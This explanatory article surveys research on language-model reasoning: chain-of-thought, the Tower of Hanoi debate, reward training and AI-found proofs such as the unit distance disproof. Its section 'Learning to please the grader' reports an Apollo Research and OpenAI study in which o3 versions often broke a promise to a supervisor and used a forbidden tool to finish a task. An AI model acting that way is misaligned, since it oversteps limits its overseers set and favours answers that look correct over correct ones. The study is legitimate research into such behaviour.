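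The score can undervalue a step such as "let x be the number of apples", which gives the model little information about the answer at that moment but may be needed for later steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps, and the model mostly kept its accuracy when it answered from the rest. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy. These results don't show that the model could have written the useful steps without the others. There is better evidence from a model they trained on 300 shortened examples, which then wrote a third fewer tokens (488 instead of 732 on average) with its accuracy unchanged at 88%.

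The useful steps contain mostly results. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), researchers deleted everything from the steps except numbers and symbols, and models did about as well as before. *State over Tokens* (2025) concludes from findings like this that the steps store the state of a calculation so that it can continue, and that we shouldn't read them as an explanation of it. Similarly, someone who jots numbers in a margin may need nothing else to carry on, while another reader may learn very little from them.

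### Jogging the memory or doing the work

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, suggest that the steps work as additions to the prompt, an idea they call speculative. On this account, for any question, some extra text will make a given model more likely to answer correctly, and training on rewards teaches the model to produce such text. The text doesn't have to make sense to a reader. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that this is like mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory, when the exact words hardly matter. The idea fits his view that models do approximate retrieval.

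DeepSeek's experience with its R1 models supports part of this account. The first version wrote its steps in a mixture of English and Chinese, and accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained the model further to write readable English. Writing steps also helps models answer simple factual questions that need only a single fact. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) studied mostly such questions and found that reasoning helped mainly by making stored facts easier to recall.

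But most of this evidence comes from fairly easy questions. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what probes could recover from a model's activity with what another program could infer from its written steps. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, the probes could find the final answer almost from the start, long before the other program could infer it from the text. On harder tasks, the answer became clearer in the activity and in the text at the same pace, which suggests that the model was using the steps to reach it. *DyCon* (2026) similarly reports that shortening the reasoning does little harm on school mathematics but a lot on hard problems.

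The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. In the ball-and-cups problem, the extra text that makes a correct answer more likely is a record of where the ball is. That record could be in English, Chinese or a private code, so the steps need not be readable, as Kambhampati's account explains. But it has to encode the ball's position, and the theory explains why steps can't be arbitrary on problems with many dependent stages.

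Readable steps can also mislead people. In a study by Kambhampati's group, participants could not check a model's answers for themselves. Those who saw its steps, or a summary of them, trusted the answers more, whether the answers were right or wrong. These steps came before the answer, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition, but that alone doesn't make them a reliable explanation.

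### The Tower of Hanoi

If written steps carry the state of a calculation, a model should be able to follow a simple procedure for as long as it has room to write. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that the reasoning models of the time could not do this. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size can vary while the rules stay the same.

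The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and n discs of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disc at a time, never puts a larger disc on a smaller one, and has to get the whole stack to the third peg. To free the largest disc, the solver first moves the n − 1 others to the spare peg, and afterwards moves them back on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

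M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each new disc roughly doubles the work but requires no new idea.

The group gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. But the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and beyond that their accuracy fell to almost zero. Near the same point they began to write less, although they had most of their 64,000-token allowance left. Models without reasoning training did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but fell behind on medium ones and failed sooner.

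In the most damaging result, the models failed at about the same problem size as before even when the researchers included the solution algorithm in the prompt. The models then only had to carry out the algorithm, which should be much easier than finding it.

### Objections and answers

In Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*| the main objections appeared within days.

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiments measured how much text a model will produce rather than how well it reasons. A move takes about 10 tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Models also cut long answers short before reaching the limit. One wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

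Output limits can't explain most of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Shortening the output to save space would not by itself explain an illegal move. They did, however, drop puzzles with more than 12 discs from the revised paper.

Lawsen was clearly right to object to another puzzle, River Crossing. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. The revised version covers only smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues point out that models mostly failed with just three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves.

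Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs. The models wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result. This shows that the models could state the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues don't dispute that, but reply that such programs were probably in the training data and that they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The program is the better answer for someone who only needs the moves. But a scientist may need a model to follow a long argument that no existing program can carry out, and then the model's own reliability matters.

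### One mistake in a thousand moves

Part of the collapse is a matter of arithmetic. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it completes m moves with probability pᵐ. For ten discs,

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36 and 0.9999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.90

So a model that is right 99.9% of the time on each move still fails on almost two attempts in three. At 99.99%, it fails on one in ten. Small differences in reliability can therefore make an ability seem to appear suddenly or to be missing.

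The calculation assumes the model never corrects itself. If it checked each move and caught nine out of ten mistakes, its error rate would fall from one in a thousand moves to one in ten thousand, and its success rate would rise from 36% to 90%. This is one reason it is a practical problem when a model writes checks but doesn't use them.

Independent mistakes don't fully explain Apple's results, though. If the first error comes after about 40 moves on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disc puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. The error rate per move probably rose with the number of discs, which wouldn't happen if the model were applying the same rule equally well at every size.

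Random sampling of tokens was not the main cause either. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% under random sampling.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the AI critic Gary Marcus endorsed Apple's findings but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the puzzle with eight discs. Failure at that size is therefore weak evidence that a system can't reason, and better evidence that it is unreliable at a task a simple program does perfectly.

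### Retests and newer models

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, so that the model never had to write a long answer. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four discs and often moving the same discs back and forth.

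The River Crossing results changed greatly once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had argued. But the Hanoi result supports Apple's claim that the failures were not caused only by output limits.

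All these models are now old. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers had trained those models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem. He thought the results worth another look but gave no figures, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the same puzzles on GPT-5.5 or its successors. Kambhampati accepts that newer models can follow procedures for longer, if unevenly, but he thinks they have mostly learned from more examples and better rewards rather than learning the algorithms themselves.

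Related tests make Bubeck's claim plausible. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems than a leading planning program did, and many of those problems require long plans with no mistakes.

Newer models still depend on keeping their written steps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the software kept its earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed the text when it grew too long. OpenAI changed both settings together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. But the model's weights were the same in both set-ups, and the new settings let it use more of its earlier work.

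## What training on rewards adds to prediction

A base model can already write out steps, because its training text contains worked solutions. Training on checkable rewards then favours the steps that lead to correct answers.

### One round of training

Suppose a model solves a certain mathematics problem on about a quarter of its attempts. In one round of training on checkable rewards, the model writes a group of, say, eight solutions, which differ because it picks tokens at random. A verifier compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then scores each attempt against its group. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses

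advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these numbers. The changed model then tries the next problems.

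For a right attempt, this is the same kind of adjustment as in pretraining. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, point out that if every attempt were right and had a weight of 1, the method would amount to ordinary training on the model's own text. But pretraining raises the probability of whatever people wrote, including their common mistakes. Training on rewards needs only a way to check the answer, so a solution that nobody has written can receive the full reward, while a common mistake receives none.

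The model must produce a right attempt before the algorithm can reinforce it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rewards for such a problem have no effect on the weights. The hardest problems, which the model most needs to learn from, therefore contribute the least. A group of eight contains both right and wrong attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸, where p is the success rate. This probability is 90% when p is 25%, 15% when p is 2%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

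### Does it create new abilities?

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers give it many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that is right 2% of the time has a pass@10 of 18% and a pass@100 of 87%, because 0.98¹⁰⁰ is about 0.13.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%, and training raises the rate for A to 90% but lowers the rate for B to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but the average pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

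In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reward-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The models had 7 billion to 32 billion weights, and the tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

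Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions, and that training on rewards only made those solutions more frequent. A distilled model, which is trained on solutions written by a stronger model, did better than the base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may get the answer by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test used in this debate, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as correct only if its steps were also sound, as judged by another language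 model. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts.

Luck can't explain all the earlier results, though. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing almost never works. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

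Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding right answers can improve steps that the verifier never checks. Suppose sound steps lead to a right answer with probability α, unsound steps with a lower probability β, and a share s of attempts have sound steps. The average advantage of the sound attempts is proportional to (1 − s)(α − β), which is positive, so training favours them. But the argument depends on α being higher than β. In the maze experiments by Kambhampati's group, the same kind of reward made valid search records rarer among correct answers.

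Another objection is that the training was too short. According to Yao and colleagues, the expected change to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so a rare but better token barely gains at first, while likely tokens that already work gain quickly. As the probabilities of those likely tokens approach 1, their gains shrink and the rare token can start to catch up. On this account, the range of a model's outputs narrows early in training and may widen later.

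Continuing the usual training does not seem to be enough. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They attribute this decline to training on problems the model could already solve. Solving a problem once in eight attempts suggests a pass@256 of nearly 100% on that problem, so more practice on it can't raise pass@256 but can still make the model's solutions less varied.

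In the same study, the trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, although it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on hard tests rose above the base model's. The model could learn from these failures because the verifier scored them −1 instead of 0, which pushes a model away from what has not worked. A fall in pass@256 is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new.

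### The evidence in late 2026

An average test score can't show which skills a model gained. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, tracked individual skills in atmospheric science. They wrote problems in which a familiar formula is no longer accurate. For example, the warming effect of extra carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the increase only when the increase is small. For a doubling, the proportional formula gives 5.35 watts per square metre, but the correct logarithmic formula gives 3.71.

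The researchers gave two models, with 8 billion and 9 billion weights, 64 attempts at every problem before training them with rewards. Across the two models, there were 19 cases in which a model never solved a type of problem. Reward training taught the model that type in only three of these cases. The researchers then gave one model extra training on eight types it had not learned, and it learned none of them. For seven of those types, it made about 8,500 attempts at each and never earned a reward.

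Ran and colleagues took 17 types of problem on which reward training had failed and randomly assigned zero, one, two or four worked examples to each. Having examples raised final accuracy by 61 percentage points. With one example, reward training raised accuracy from 3.3% to 55.0%. The example supplied a method the model had almost never used, and the rewards made the model use it more reliably.

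Cai and colleagues got a similar result in mathematics. In each of three rounds, they trained models on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of the models' ability, then trained them with rewards. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

The new method doesn't have to come from a teacher. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had never solved a hard task learned it from rewards alone once researchers added easier versions to the training. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) sums up the recent research similarly: reward training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, longer or staged training can go further, and new strategies are built only from skills the base model already has.

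In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested how rare a solution can be before training on rewards misses it. They trained very small models in an artificial puzzle world. A model had a 50% chance of learning a rare correct action when it trained on enough groups of attempts that about 35 of them were expected to contain a success. At a success rate of 0.1% and eight attempts per group, that takes about 4,400 groups. The threshold varied with the training settings, so the figure is only a rough guide for large models.

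The line between a new ability and a more reliable one is also less clear than the debate suggests, because mistakes compound over a long solution, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If training raises a model's success rate on each of 20 steps from 50% to 95%, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from about one in a million to 36%. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for anyone using it, solving the whole problem is a new ability.

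*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that reward training increased the length of mazes a model could solve from two steps to about six. The base model succeeded on less than 1% of longer mazes, but even a 0.5% success rate per attempt would give it a 72% chance of solving a maze at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). Reward training may therefore have added a new ability or made an existing one much more reliable.

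Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and far less training than leading companies use. Frontier models that reasoned at length solved 97% to 99% of a set of harder problems from Ran and colleagues. Outsiders can't tell how much of that success came from training on rewards, because they can't test the base models.

### What changes inside the network

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) looked for new concepts inside three small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights) as the models learned noughts and crosses from rewards. The game has only 5,478 positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them. After training, the models chose a best move 27% to 76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the original models in the same answer format.

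Probes found almost no new information in the best of the three after training. Before training, the probes could already detect perfectly whose turn it was and how far the game had gone. They were less successful at detecting strategic situations, such as having to block, and at recognising rotated or mirrored boards, and training hardly changed this. Training did change how prominent some of the information was. For example, the stage of the game became a much stronger feature of the middle layers.

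Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to use information already in the prompt rather than to form strategic concepts. But their probes read the model's activity only at the last token of the prompt, before it had written any steps, so they would have missed it if training had taught the model to work out a threat while writing. The result is good evidence about how these small models represent a board, but it only weakly supports conclusions about what reasoning models do over thousands of tokens.

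*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which also studied model internals, found that short training mostly taught a model to format its answers. Ignoring formatting errors, a further 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. In a separate test, the researchers took 29 school problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

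### Why mathematics and programming came first

Training on rewards needs many marked attempts. In one of Yue and colleagues' set-ups, a single update used 128 problems with eight attempts each, or 1,024 solutions. A program can quickly mark that many answers to mathematics problems. If each answer were a proposed catalyst that took a chemist a week to test, the tests for one update would take the chemist about 20 years.

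Kambhampati gives a related reason in Quanta Magazine. Coding and mathematics supply clear rewards because it is possible to check whether code runs and whether a proof is correct, and both fields also have plenty of examples of written steps.

Where no program can decide whether an answer is good, developers can train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its score as the reward. This makes training possible in many more fields, but the reward is only as good as the second model's predictions.

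### Do the skills carry over?

Some skills carry over to related fields. Ran and colleagues trained a model on 190 problems in atmospheric science. Its accuracy rose by 24 points on new problems of the same kind, and by 19 points on problems from hydrology, soil science, environmental chemistry and ecology. Random rewards produced no such gain, so the improvement came from rewarding correct answers. But Wen and colleagues found no improvement on Minerva after training on mathematics alone, perhaps because Minerva includes physics problems and restricts the format of answers less.

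A model can also get better at calculating while getting worse at judging whether the calculation applies. Ran and colleagues asked their models whether the standard formula was valid for each problem. On the types of problem the models had learned to solve, training on answers made them worse at telling valid uses from invalid ones, by about 10 points for one model and 15 for the other. When the researchers also rewarded this judgement, it improved greatly, even on types of problem outside the training. The models improved at what the reward measured, and they could get the number right without saying when a formula fails.

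A program can check the answers to all these tests, even when the field is new to the model. Other questions, such as which of two research programmes is more promising, need someone to judge the answers, which makes it hard both to train on them and to measure transfer to them. There is therefore much less evidence of transfer to these questions than of transfer between checkable ones.

### Learning to please the grader

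Rewards can also teach a model to aim for whatever output passes the grader, the program that scores it. This is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the right thing, such a model behaves just like one that aims to do the task properly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

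In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to finish a programming task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding finishing, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty, a difference of 78 points. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, a difference of 16 points.

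Later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership rather than the grader, the model's preference changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. Still, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it was weak or uncertain on some of them. The versions without safety training also differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

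When a sound checker will examine a proof, a model that optimizes for the grader's approval is mostly harmless, because only a correct proof will pass. The risk is greater for a question that no grader can check, such as why an experiment failed. Højmark and colleagues argue that without a grader, nothing ties such a model's behaviour to what its developers intended, and that with a flawed grader, the model will favour answers that look correct over answers that are correct. They did not test scientific explanations. But if they are right, a model's good record on checkable problems is weak evidence that a scientist can trust its explanation of the failed experiment, because a model that optimized only for graders' approval could have earned the same record.

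## How models have proved new theorems

Most of the evidence that language models can produce new knowledge comes from mathematics, partly because a proof can be checked regardless of who or what wrote it. Many of the test cases come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand problems before his death in 1996. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, which lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to the research group Epoch AI.

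### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had not known about. Weil deleted the post, according to The Decoder.

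This was retrieval, because the model located answers that already existed. The columnist Parmy Olson (2025) went further, writing in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them. That fairly corrects Weil's claim but undervalues the search. A paper can settle an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, so finding it may require seeing that two differently worded statements are equivalent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later explained, in a post that Marcus quotes, that he had been excited about help with navigating existing research, not about AI discovering results on its own. In the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly through this kind of search.

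The first new results came soon afterwards and were small. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports four new results in mathematics, which its human authors checked and described as modest. In January 2026 a Cambridge undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, and a friend used GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, to solve another problem on the list. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* calls this the first autonomous solution of an Erdős problem.

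### The unit distance problem

A model first solved a famous problem in May 2026. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points, each 1 from the next, gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid until some of its diagonals had length 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, a step of a across and b up has length √(a² + b²). Since 5 = 1² + 2², the eight steps (±1, ±2) and (±2, ±1) have length √5. If the grid shrinks by a factor of √5, those steps have length 1, and every point away from the edge has eight neighbours at that distance. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives each point away from the edge 16 neighbours at distance 1.

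More neighbours do not always mean more pairs, because long steps often lead off the edge of the grid. This is how the counts work out for a grid of 16 by 16 points:

| Squared length of the step | Neighbours of a point far from the edge | Pairs at distance 1 among 256 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 5 | 8 | 840 |
| 25 | 12 | 976 |
| 65 | 16 | 912 |

On a larger grid, 65 gives more pairs than 25, and the best number continues to increase as the grid grows. Erdős showed that the best choice gives at least n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, every sufficiently large set of n points has fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

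An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its proof constructs n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs one unit apart, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The proof gave no value for δ. A companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), simplified the proof and obtained a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of the nine soon raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026). With the smaller δ, n must have about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^δ reaches 2. With Sawin's, it must have about 22 digits.

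### What the model changed

To see where the 16 steps for 65 come from, write a step (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Numbers of this kind with whole a and b are the Gaussian integers. Some ordinary primes split into two factors among them:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a number with squared length 5 × 13 = 65. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, which is the step (4, 7), and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i, which is (8, −1). There are four such products, and rotating each by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives 16 steps. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of steps. But the primes get larger, so the steps get longer and the grid has to grow to contain them.

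Number fields are other systems of numbers with their own integers, which are natural to try in place of the Gaussian integers. In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains that someone who tried this would probably have stopped, because the method gives exactly Erdős's bound for any single field and nothing therefore suggests that a different field would help.

The model used an infinite sequence of fields of increasing degree. The degree is the number of coordinates needed to specify a number in the field, which is 2 for the Gaussian integers. In a suitable field of degree 2f, one ordinary prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors instead of one pair, so getting more choices no longer requires ever larger primes. In the companion paper, the number theorist Arul Shankar describes the model as fixing the primes and varying the field, the reverse of what Erdős did.

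The simplified proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Take a field of degree 2f in which 101 splits into f pairs of factors. If k factors come from each pair, there are k + 1 ways to divide them between its two members, and so (k + 1)^f combinations in all.
2. A combination does not always correspond to a single number. The combinations fall into h classes, and comparing two from the same class does give a number, whose length is exactly 1. The fullest class has at least (k + 1)^f / h members, so there are at least that many numbers of length 1.
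3. The numbers of the field form a regular grid in 2f dimensions. Take the grid points in a bounded region and project them onto the plane. Two points that differ by one of the numbers of length 1 land exactly 1 apart.
4. The number of points is at most B^f, and each has on average at least A^f neighbours at distance 1, up to a constant factor, where A and B do not depend on f. If A is above 1, the number of neighbours is at least a fixed power of the number of points, with δ = log A / log B. For example, A = 2 and B = 1,000 would give δ = 0.1.

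The argument fails if the number of classes, h, grows so fast with the degree that A drops below 1, so it requires fields that stay fairly simple as their degree increases. Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s provides infinite towers of such fields, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to make chosen primes split in them.

### What was known and what was new

Most parts of the proof had been in the literature for years. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a class-counting argument like the one in step 2 for a different purpose, and other researchers had used grids from the same towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. A high-dimensional grid is an obvious choice for those two problems because they involve many dimensions, whereas the unit distance problem is about a flat surface. The new idea was to let the degree grow without limit in the flat problem,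 and Alon and colleagues describe the two lemmas that make this work as the key novelty.

In the companion paper, Bloom writes that to find the proof, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős and most experts believed, expect other number fields to be worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman came close. He had looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree and thought of letting the degree increase, but such attempts are hard to think through and often fail. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right experts would have found the counterexample in about as much time as they spent studying the model's proof, but nobody had a reason to bring them together to look for one.

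Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring how hard such a proof is to find by the length of the shortest series of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. A hint of k bits saves at most about 2^k attempts, because the expert could instead try every possible hint of that length. That is 1,024 attempts for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40. For this proof, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which is surprising but takes only one bit. The second would in effect be to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small. Gowers thinks the whole series is fairly short. He guesses that Guth and Katz's proof of a related conjecture, about how many different distances there must be between n points, would need a much longer one.

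An informal experiment fits this view. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, a publicly available model, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. It seems GPT-5.5 could carry out the argument but needed help choosing the direction.

The mathematicians who studied the proof were impressed. Noga Alon called it an outstanding achievement because the model had succeeded where many excellent researchers had failed. Gowers would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation. He was also relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, since a proof would probably have required a major new idea. Shankar, who read the chain of thought, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Most of the chain of thought was about building a counterexample. The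 model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. Bloom gave a "moderated yes" to the question of whether people now understand the subject better. The proof shows that number theory has more to offer geometry than mathematicians had suspected, but it adds no powerful new geometric tools.

The original proof was more complicated than necessary. The model drew its choices from many primes at once, which requires a delicate balance, and Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The proof also failed to cite closely related work. Wood points out that mathematicians would assume a person who did this had found the ideas independently. They can't assume that about the model, because it had in some sense read the earlier papers.

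### How often the model succeeded

The proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI says the model had no special training for mathematics and no additional software to guide its search for a proof. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Afterwards, it measured how often its models could solve this problem with different amounts of computation. Even with the largest token budget, the model succeeded only about half the time.

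Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, compared the company's curve with what repeated short attempts would achieve. Doubling the length of the reasoning raised the success rate more than doubling the number of attempts would, as one would expect if later parts of the reasoning build on earlier ones. Rybin also estimated that the full chain of thought would cost no more than about $100. This assumes that it was 20 times longer than OpenAI's 120-page summary, and so had at most two million tokens.

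That figure covers one successful attempt and leaves out the failures, on this problem and others. Wood similarly complains that the announcement as a whole omits the times when AI claimed a proof and was wrong. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of the public model, solved about 0.4% of minor open problems with one attempt at each. He thinks this mostly reflects a small group of problems that the model can solve, rather than a small chance of solving any given problem.

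### Generating and checking

Daniel Litt, another author of the companion paper, notes that the best autonomous results have come from giving models whole lists of problems, some of which they solve. This requires a way to recognise a correct answer, and some systems check answers as part of the search.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to write programs, which other software runs and scores. The model then tries to improve on the highest-scoring ones. For the unit distance problem, a program might output the coordinates of 256 points, and the score would be the number of pairs at distance 1. Four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 optimisation problems and found that it beat the best published results in some cases. People still had to turn each problem into a score and work out what the output meant.

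Understanding AI notes some similarity between this kind of optimisation and the unit distance result, since both improve on a known construction. But a search guided by a score would probably have moved away from the new construction. Understanding AI illustrates the construction with an arrangement of 1,345 points that has 5,916 pairs at distance 1, while Erdős's method gets 7,632 such pairs from a square grid of 1,296 points. The new kind of arrangement does better only when the number of points is very large. To see this advantage, the model needed an argument about numbers of points too large for any program to test.

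A model that writes its proofs in Lean doesn't need a score. Lean can check every step of any proof written in its language, including proofs of statements about infinitely many cases.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for s above 1 is

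ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which has a natural extension to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have real part ½.

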